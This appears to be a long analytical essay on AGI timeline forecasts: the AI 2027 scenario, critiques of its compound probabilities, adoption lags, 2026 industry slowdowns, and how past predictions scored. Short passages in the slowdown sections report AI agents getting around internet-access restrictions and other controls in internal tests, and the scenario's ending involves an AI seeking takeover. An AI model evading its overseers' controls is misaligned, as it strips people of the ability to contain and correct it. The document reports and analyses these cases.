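Hassabis's lists of missing abilities have changed little, while his predicted dates for AGI have moved. In January 2025 he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and scientific invention, and put AGI three to five years away (Kantrowitz 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). Most of these abilities were still on his lists in 2026. In an undated podcast, he said that larger training runs now bring somewhat smaller gains than they did at first (reported in The Decoder, *Deepmind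 CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). He seems to see the missing abilities more as weak but improving than as either present or absent. That view fits the results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI better than the claim of "no progress" does, but there is still no comparable test result for learning on the job.

### From method to product to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, adoption by particular users, and the wider changes that follow as whole industries reorganise.

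Each step has its own delays. A language model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, so developers have to find out what the work involves and make a product reliable enough for it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go from impressive demonstrations to a limited commercial service, because rare failures can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The tool predicted sepsis well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

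Adoption then depends on people and organisations. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came only after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. This took about 40 years, and a better motor would not have shortened it by much.

In the 2026 data, AI use grew faster than its measured benefits. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and by the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use it by about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed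 at 37%.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding were about 36% of the work on a release and AI had not sped up the rest, making coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 1.3 times as many releases. The extra releases may also be worth little if nobody wants them.

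Revenue suggests that adoption is not slow. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice the median forecast in a survey that Epoch AI analysed. Customers may be paying for experiments that they will later abandon, but that becomes less likely the longer their spending keeps growing.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why companies are slow to adopt AI. He blames the abilities that models lack, not cautious managers. If he is right, adoption should jump once AI can learn a job as a new employee does, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that it should stay slow even then. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please! in May 2026, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in part, arguing that a record task length would not by itself persuade companies to hand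 work over. Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expects change to be very uneven and then sudden, because once someone has worked out how to make AI do a task, that task stays automated.

### Use inside AI companies

Nearly all of this is compatible with forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because the company that built such a system would be the first to use it. Developers don't need to win over a customer or wait for a regulator before using their own model, and they can test it on their own code the day it finishes training. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, concerns this kind of use. A flat share of companies reporting higher earnings is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

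AI companies still depend partly on the wider economy, though. Most of the money for Anthropic's computing commitments has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay. If adoption stalled for several years, research would eventually run short of chips. That would do little to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since companies have already built or ordered most of the hardware they will use that year, but it would matter a great deal for forecasts of the 2030s.

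Internal use also brings forward only some of the forecast dates. If an automated laboratory invented better methods every week, hospitals would still have to test each resulting product. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about how long AI takes to change most jobs even if the AI Futures Project is right about when AI research becomes automated. They would still disagree about what happens next, because AI 2027 forecasts that superintelligent AI will design and run its own factories within a year or so, instead of waiting for existing firms to reorganise.

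## Whether a 2027 schedule needs everything to go to plan

Even if AI can acquire the abilities it lacks, critics object that a 2027 date requires too many things to happen one after another, each on time. A long chain of events can be unlikely even when every event in it is likely. The strength of this objection depends on whether the forecast covers the whole AI 2027 story or only one milestone in it.

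### The objection and its arithmetic

Marcus wrote *The “AI 2027” Scenario* before GPT-5 came out, and in it he calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots". The first longshot is Agent-1, an AI that is already great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Marcus gave this a small chance, because few major advances go from conception to full implementation in six months and because the field has a long record of broken promises, such as driverless cars everywhere by 2017.

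Each later model depends on the one before. Agent-2 never stops learning, which would solve an old research problem, and Agent-3 gets a new kind of memory within a few months. Marcus complains that the scenario never explains how OpenBrain builds any of these models. In the scenario, Agent-2 produces training data day and night, but such data has mostly helped with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and nobody knows how to generate reliable data on questions like what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

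He then supposes that the dark ending needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is 0.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 1 in 26 billion.

Other critics make the same point without the multiplication. Yann LeCun has said that human-level AI in five to ten years would require every current plan to succeed and no unexpected obstacles to appear, which he thought would almost certainly not happen. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, thinks AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like AI 2027 to come true. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay any complete social change.

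The objection doesn't need odds as long as Marcus's. Independent steps that are each likely still multiply to a low total:

| Chance of each step | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

Readers tend to miss this because added detail makes a story easier to picture, even though it also makes the story less likely to be true. Marcus explains this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda. Many people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

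### Three different claims

Critics and defenders often argue past each other because they are discussing different claims. One is that the story comes true as written. Another is that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027. A weaker one is that a SAR arrives within some years, say by 2032. They need very different things:

| Condition | Story as written | SAR in 2027 | SAR by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
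| AI becomes good enough to run AI research | By September 2027 | By December 2027 | By 2032 |
| Models pass on their internal state instead of written notes | Needed | Other methods might do | Other methods might do |
| China steals the leading model | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The committee votes 6–4 to continue | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The AI wants to take over | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
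| Factories switch to making robots | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Nobody deliberately slows AI down | Needed | Needed, apart from short delays | Less important |

The objection defeats the first claim, but Lifland and his co-authors never disputed that. He told AXRP that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Vaguer statements would have been more likely to come true, but he thought it useful to work out events in full and give other people something specific to disagree with.

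Multiplying the probabilities of a story's details is a poor way to choose between early and late dates for AGI, because any detailed story gets a low probability. A story as detailed as a 2027 scenario could have AGI arriving in 2045, after a named company goes bankrupt in 2029 and a particular treaty is signed in 2034. If it had ten independent details with a 50% chance each, its probability would be about 0.1%, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect AGI before 2045.

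The claim about 2027 doesn't depend on most of Marcus's eight events. They include reliability, a new kind of memory, specific political choices, the motives of future machines, and humans putting up no resistance. Of these, only reliability is clearly necessary for a SAR. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated their date from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, without including story events such as a theft or a committee vote.

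Marcus partly accepts the distinction. He calls the timelines supplement thoughtful and thinks it makes a decent case that superhuman coding *could* come in 2027. He also won't promise that AGI is more than ten years away. But he concludes from the improbability of the ending that the scenario almost certainly underestimates the time left before AGI, "by years if not decades". The multiplication can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't estimate when AGI would arrive if the story is wrong.

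Reports that the authors have abandoned 2027 reflect a similar confusion, since a median after 2027 still leaves some probability that AGI arrives in 2027. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took their later dates to mean that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". In early 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2030, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave it roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2027.

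### Steps that succeed or fail together

Even the few steps that a SAR does need shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. The correct rule for three events is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the later factors can be much higher than the separate chances of B and C. Success at one step is often evidence that the next is easier than people feared.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy, in the sense that more training reliably produces the missing skills, and a 50% chance that it is hard. Each step has a 95% chance of success in the easy case and 65% in the hard one, so its overall chance is 80%, as in the first row of the earlier table. The chance of completing all the steps is now higher:

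| | Independent steps | Steps that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All of 5 steps | 33% | 44% |
| All of 10 steps | 11% | 31% |
| Steps 6 to 10, once the first 5 have succeeded | 33% | 69% |

The last row matters most to someone forecasting in late 2026. If AI has already passed several steps, research is probably easy, so AI is more likely to pass the remaining steps than it seemed at the start.

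Lifland gave AXRP a reason to expect this pattern. Most of his uncertainty, both about when AI will automate coding and about how fast it will improve afterwards, comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. If AI automates coding within a year, that will have taken relatively little of either, so the later steps will probably take relatively little too. This is why, in the AI Futures Model, a takeoff as fast as the scenario's is about twice as common in simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027 as in all simulations.

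Shared causes also increase the chance that several steps fail together. For example, if success on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to research judgement, several steps fail for the same reason. In the invented example, the chance that at least three of the five steps fail is 12%, compared with 6% if the steps are independent. A forecaster who uses correlation to raise the odds of meeting a 2027 schedule therefore has to raise the odds of a long delay too.

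A step is also more likely to happen if there are several ways to achieve it. Suppose an AI researcher needs to remember what it has learned over several months, and three independent approaches each have a 40% chance of making this possible in time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 78%. Someone writing a scenario has to pick one approach, so a critic may be objecting to an approach with a 40% chance of working when the milestone itself has a 78% chance. If all three approaches depend on the same training technique, though, a flaw in it could make them fail together, and the chance that at least one works is closer to 40%.

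### What one delay does to the rest

Marcus says that if one longshot is late, "the entire timeline is moved back", and also that if any step doesn't happen, the whole scenario fails. He describes these consequences as if they were the same, but later steps can still follow a delayed one, and the sequence ends only if a step never happens.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought real progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and they calculated the effect of a general delay of that size. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start would slip by about 11 months and the end by about 17, but the order of events would be the same. Before allowing for help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further.

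Whether a delay moves a milestone out of 2027 depends on how late in the year the forecast puts it, and the November methods differ a lot on this. The filtered model's median for a SAR is February 2027, so a ten-month delay would still leave it in the year. The research-taste method gives July or September, which leaves three to five months. The labour-uplift method gives a date after 2027 even without a delay. So a forecaster who relies on the research-taste method has much more reason to worry about one failed training run than someone who relies on the filtered model.

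### Why schedules made of typical stages run late

Delays can also add much more time than early finishes save, because a six-month stage can finish at most six months early but can easily finish three years late. If stage lengths are skewed like this, the median time for the whole schedule is usually longer than the sum of the stages' medians.

Take an invented plan with four stages, one after another. Each has a 25% chance of taking 2 months, a 50% chance of taking 4 and a 25% chance of taking 12, whatever happens to the others. The median for every stage is 4 months, so a planner who adds up the typical lengths gets 16. The actual totals are:

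| Total length | Probability |
|---|---|
| 16 months or less | 32% |
| 18 to 24 months | 42% |
| 28 months or more | 26% |

The median total is 22 months, 6 more than the planner's figure. A single 12-month stage adds 8 months to the schedule, and the other three stages can save at most 6, by taking 2 months each. The chance of at least one 12-month stage is 68%. If work began at the end of August 2026, the planner would announce a finish date of the end of December 2027, but the chance of finishing by then would be only 32%. It would rise to 43% by the end of April 2028 and first pass 50% at the end of June.

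The same plan has a 95% chance of finishing within three years, so the objection is much weaker against a forecast with a later deadline. But extra time doesn't help if a stage is impossible. If each stage also had an independent 5% chance of never finishing, the plan would have at most an 81% chance of success, however late the deadline.

Correlation between the stages shrinks the gap between the two medians. If all four stages were always short, typical or long together, the total would be 8, 16 or 48 months. The median would then be 16 months, but there would be a 25% chance of the plan taking four years.

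Lifland's own forecasts show the effect. In the AXRP interview, which used figures from before April 2026, his median dates for an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. He explained that the difference comes from adding two distributions with long tails. For example, his median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but his 80th percentile was around ten.

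This is a fair criticism of the scenario's calendar. The story moves through each stage at roughly the speed its authors thought typical, but a real sequence would probably include one long stage. Their simulations handle delays correctly, because each run draws a length for every stage and adds them up. That may partly explain why the takeoff supplement's median date for superintelligence is four months later than the story's.

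Surprises can also make dates earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". In November, Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration at Anthropic "very unexpected". The largest surprises in 2026 were not delays, although someone who thinks of the forecast as a plan would expect nearly every surprise to be one.

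A forecast that extends a trend already allows for ordinary setbacks. AI companies had failed training runs, late chips and ideas that didn't work throughout the years covered by METR's measurements of time horizons, and horizons still kept doubling. Extending the trend assumes that companies will have about as much trouble as before, but it doesn't allow for an obstacle that hasn't come up since 2019, such as a deliberate decision to slow down.

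### The companies that slowed down in 2026

The November forecast of a SAR in 2027 depends on there being "no substantial deliberate slowdown". By December, several companies had taken small, deliberate steps to slow their own work.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

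In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI riskier but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants laws that include limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists further proposals, including safety tests that would let a government authority block a model. It also quotes Congressman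 Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic has suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

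Other work continued. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its September pause either ended quickly or didn't cover all the work behind that model. *AI #197* on thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to admit some outside evaluators. OpenAI has also proposed measuring the pace of AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published how its own models' scores have changed. An agreed measure would make a speed limit easier to write, but wouldn't slow development by itself.

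### How much these steps would delay a date

A six-week delay in pretraining is small on the scale of these forecasts. It would move a SAR expected at the end of September 2027 to the middle of November, still within the year. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with Anthropic's lead. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of this length can lose a company its lead.

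The effect of one company slowing down also depends on whether that company would have been first. Suppose three companies each have an independent 25% chance of building a SAR by the end of 2027. The chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If one company slows down and its chance drops to 15%, the chance that at least one succeeds drops only to 52%. A slowdown at Anthropic would have a larger effect if Anthropic were well ahead. METR's findings might suggest that it is, but no outsider has made a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

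A compulsory waiting period would affect every American company, but the delay it caused would usually be shorter than the wait itself. Researchers could keep using the old model in the meantime. If the old model multiplies the pace of research by *a* and the new one would multiply it by *b*, a wait of *w* days delays later work by about

w × (1 − a/b)

days. The table applies this to the scenario's multipliers for algorithmic progress.

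| New model | Rise in the multiplier | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 1.5 to 3 | 7 days | 45 days |
| Agent-3 | 3 to 4 | 4 days | 23 days |
| Agent-4 | 10 to 50 | 11 days | 72 days |

Only the first two delays come before the scenario's SAR, which is Agent-4. Even under the 90-day rule, they would add about ten weeks, moving Agent-4 from September to late November 2027. The rule puts the scenario's date for superintelligence at more risk than a SAR in 2027, because it delays work most when a new model is far better than the old one, which is the effect Amodei wants. The calculation assumes that each new model is a separate product. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, so a law would have to define when an updated model counts as new.

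Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has really changed course. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, describes the company as still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a better example. Judging by the evidence from December, the voluntary measures are probably too small to count as the "substantial" slowdown that the authors' forecast excludes. A law that let an agency extend the waiting period indefinitely, or a ban like the one Casar proposes, clearly would.

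### How forecasters treat a slowdown

Most of the early forecasts, including Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's, leave out the possibility of a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi, says that slowing or pausing AI development would lengthen timelines, but doesn't estimate by how much. LEAP's panelists gave a year for AGI without being told to assume no slowdown, so their answers should already allow for the effects of politics.

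To compare the two kinds of forecast, a reader has to add the missing probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 15% with one. The overall chance depends on how likely a slowdown is:

| Chance of a substantial slowdown | Overall chance of a SAR in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% |

A forecaster can therefore call a SAR in 2027 likely if nobody slows down and still think that it probably won't happen.

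The overall chance may be lower still, because fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. Amodei began asking for speed limits when AI had started to accelerate Anthropic's research, and OpenAI paused training after its agents became capable enough to get around its controls. If this pattern continues, companies and governments will be most inclined to slow down when a SAR is about to arrive. In the middle row of the table, the average chance of a slowdown stays at 30% if it is 40% in the cases where a SAR would otherwise arrive in 2027 and 15% in the rest. But the chance of getting a SAR in 2027 with no slowdown then drops from 42% to 36%.

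But the closer a company thinks it is to a SAR, the more it stands to lose by pausing and letting a rival get there first, and AI 2027 relies on this fear to keep OpenBrain going. In the scenario, the decision whether to stop comes only in October 2027, after the company has a SAR. Real companies began to hold back models and training runs more than a year before that date. Those pauses were short, but they make the scenario's assumption that nobody stops in time seem less reliable than it did in April 2025.

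The condition also makes the forecast harder to test. Kokotajlo and Lifland want a slowdown. In the same summer that they revised their dates, their team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about how to achieve one, and proposals for American regulation. If governments impose a slowdown and no SAR arrives in 2027, the forecast won't have been wrong. If companies lose only a few months to voluntary delays and a SAR arrives in spring 2028, critics can say that the date failed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland can reply that the delays were substantial. They could prevent much of that argument by stating now how many months of delay they would count as substantial.

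## How earlier predictions have scored

Nobody can score a 2027 forecast before the end of 2027, but the predictions it implies for earlier years can be checked sooner. If AI is going to automate coding in 2027, then test scores, revenue and datacentres should have reached roughly predictable levels by the end of 2025. A forecast that is far off on those levels probably has the wrong date too. Getting them right is weaker evidence that the date is correct, because someone who expects AGI in 2045 may have predicted the same levels.

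### The authors' grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is easy to check because it gives dated figures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating a "pace of progress" for each quantity. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, until around October. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about a third.

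The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 quantities concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. To keep those seven from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and settled on about 65%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication. That would take 36 months at 58% of the pace, until April 2028, and 25 months at 84%, until May 2027, so the choice of average moves the date by 11 months.

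| AI 2027's prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Late |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | About October | Late |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| 80% time horizon on course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the required pace | On time |
| Much larger training runs | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's | Probably late |
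| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead | Closer race than predicted |

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. The figure of 1.04 comes from comparing actual progress with a typical run of the April 2025 model, among runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Measured against the faulty graph on the scenario's website, the pace is only 0.66. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what the team published, because readers saw the graph, but 1.04 is the better guide to whether a 2027 date was still possible.

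The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning AI's help to researchers. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this figure describes how fast uplift grew, not how large it was, and that it is low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. AI Futures Project put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. In an invented example, the team thinks uplift is 1.2 and will reach 1.5 within a year, then learns that it really started at 1.05 and reached 1.25. Uplift grew by 0.2, two-thirds of the predicted 0.3, but measured from the mistaken starting level it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

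In a note of July 2026 the authors raised their overall figure to "more like 75%", and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. The figure rose partly because progress was faster and partly because some old predictions had been dropped from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench Verified prediction had been a clear miss. In the August review, Lifland and colleagues also counted a miss in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, which had China merging its companies' research, because they found no sign that this had happened.

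People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient, especially on predictions without numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their predictions of this kind to be on schedule. They had good grounds for some, such as the prediction that specialised coding agents would take off while general assistants struggled to find users. Others required more judgement, such as the prediction that by late 2025 AI systems would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without being pushed into it. Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide how far the "MechaHitler" episode contradicted this, since users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. As a reader commented under the post, nobody can yet grade claims about whether a model is aligned, and the scenario's endings depend on those claims.

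There is little sign that the AI 2027 team graded itself leniently. It published its spreadsheet and preferred the average that gave it the lower score. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gave a more favorable result, finding in autumn 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. However, the team's grade of 65% suited the later dates it had adopted by then. The grades also depend on the quality of the data. In November, after METR's assessment, the team moved uplift from the most overdue item to about five months ahead of the scenario.

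More predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. The leading company is predicted to have annualised revenue of $55 billion by then, and in a typical run of the April 2025 model, AI has an 80% time horizon of about three work-weeks (120 hours). Anthropic has already passed the revenue figure. Todd's indirect estimate for the best models in November is 30 to 40 hours, nearly two doublings short of the predicted time horizon.

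### Forecasts by panels, researchers and the public

AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures, but many other forecasts from the same period predicted progress that was too slow, often missing by more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. For his own forecasts, he also checks whether the result fell within his stated interval. Several of the questions come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

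| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most) | 5.7% |
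| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months takes six to 18. AI 2027 also underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

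Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to be another two percentage points will quickly end up with forecasts that are too low.

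Forecasters erred most on mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each) in about 2054. The median LEAP expert was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

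These results are only partly independent because the mathematics, programming and time-horizon tests were run on the same few models. A forecaster who underestimated those models would make forecasts that were too low on all three. Todd also chose which results to discuss, and he didn't calculate a formal score for each group.

A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 gives a stricter comparison, because its 169 superforecasters and domain experts had to state probabilities. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI later achieved on three tests. Superforecasters gave 9.3% for mathematics, 7.2% for general knowledge and 20.1% for reading, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Superforecasters gave 2.3% to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,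 which happened that July, and experts gave 8.6%. Better language models caused all four results, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, and that the superforecasters' was larger. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500.

That mistake doesn't seem to come from a general distrust of technology, since both groups in the same tournament were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This lends some support to forecasting from trends, as the AI 2027 team does, though the program did well partly because many of the quantities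 changed slowly.

People who already expected AGI soon were much better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. They were recruited mostly through the newsletter and posts of a group called AI Digest, and half of them expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
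| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents expected higher FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, and Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because some of them thought companies would hesitate to report that their models were good at hacking. The respondents are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone", though people who follow AI news closely and volunteer for a forecasting survey aren't representative of other people.

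Older records are mixed too. A 2023 Open Philanthropy review found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the first AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that their predictions had been about right on the broadest summary.

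### Early dates that failed

Bold public predictions have a very different record from panel forecasts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collects dated claims in their original wording and finds that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor marks mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this false too, at least in any sense that matters, because line counts are a poor measure of who did the work. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

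Some other deadlines are close. In 2025 Musk expected superintelligence that year or "next year for sure", so his deadline is the end of 2026. Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by "late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6% and called it unfortunate that the company had made no intermediate predictions that others could check. In January 2026, when an interviewer reminded Amodei of the date, he answered that he didn't think it would be "that far off", according to the Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). Sengupta's *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* quotes him as saying at the same event that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work.

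Optimism of this kind is as old as the field. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts that the researchers who coined the term told their funder that a "two-month, ten-man study" in 1956 could bring "a significant advance" in areas such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years, but the profession was still growing in 2026.

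In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock's view that the predictions of people who fear imminent AGI have been wrong "nearly without exception". This describes Taylor's list fairly well but is hard to reconcile with the benchmark forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed. Taylor points out that such a list leans toward wrong predictions because the people who publish striking predictions about next year are mostly those who expect a lot to happen. Panels avoid this bias by putting the same question to everyone. They also ask about different things, since most of Todd's questions concern test scores and revenue, while the failed claims are mostly about AI replacing people or surpassing them at everything.

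Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders works for some of these claims. It would extend Amodei's prediction of three to six months for code to as long as 18 months, and after ten months he reported that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves. The rule would put his newer prediction about software engineers between July 2026 and January 2029. But it is based on 18 months in which leaders were mostly describing products they were already building. The organisers of the 1956 study were wrong by a factor of hundreds, and the recent record doesn't show whether "AGI in two to three years" resembles their prediction or the ones about products.

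### From good scores to good dates

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores accurately can still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. When Epoch AI compared Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is what benchmark scores mean. Erdil could expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing workers.

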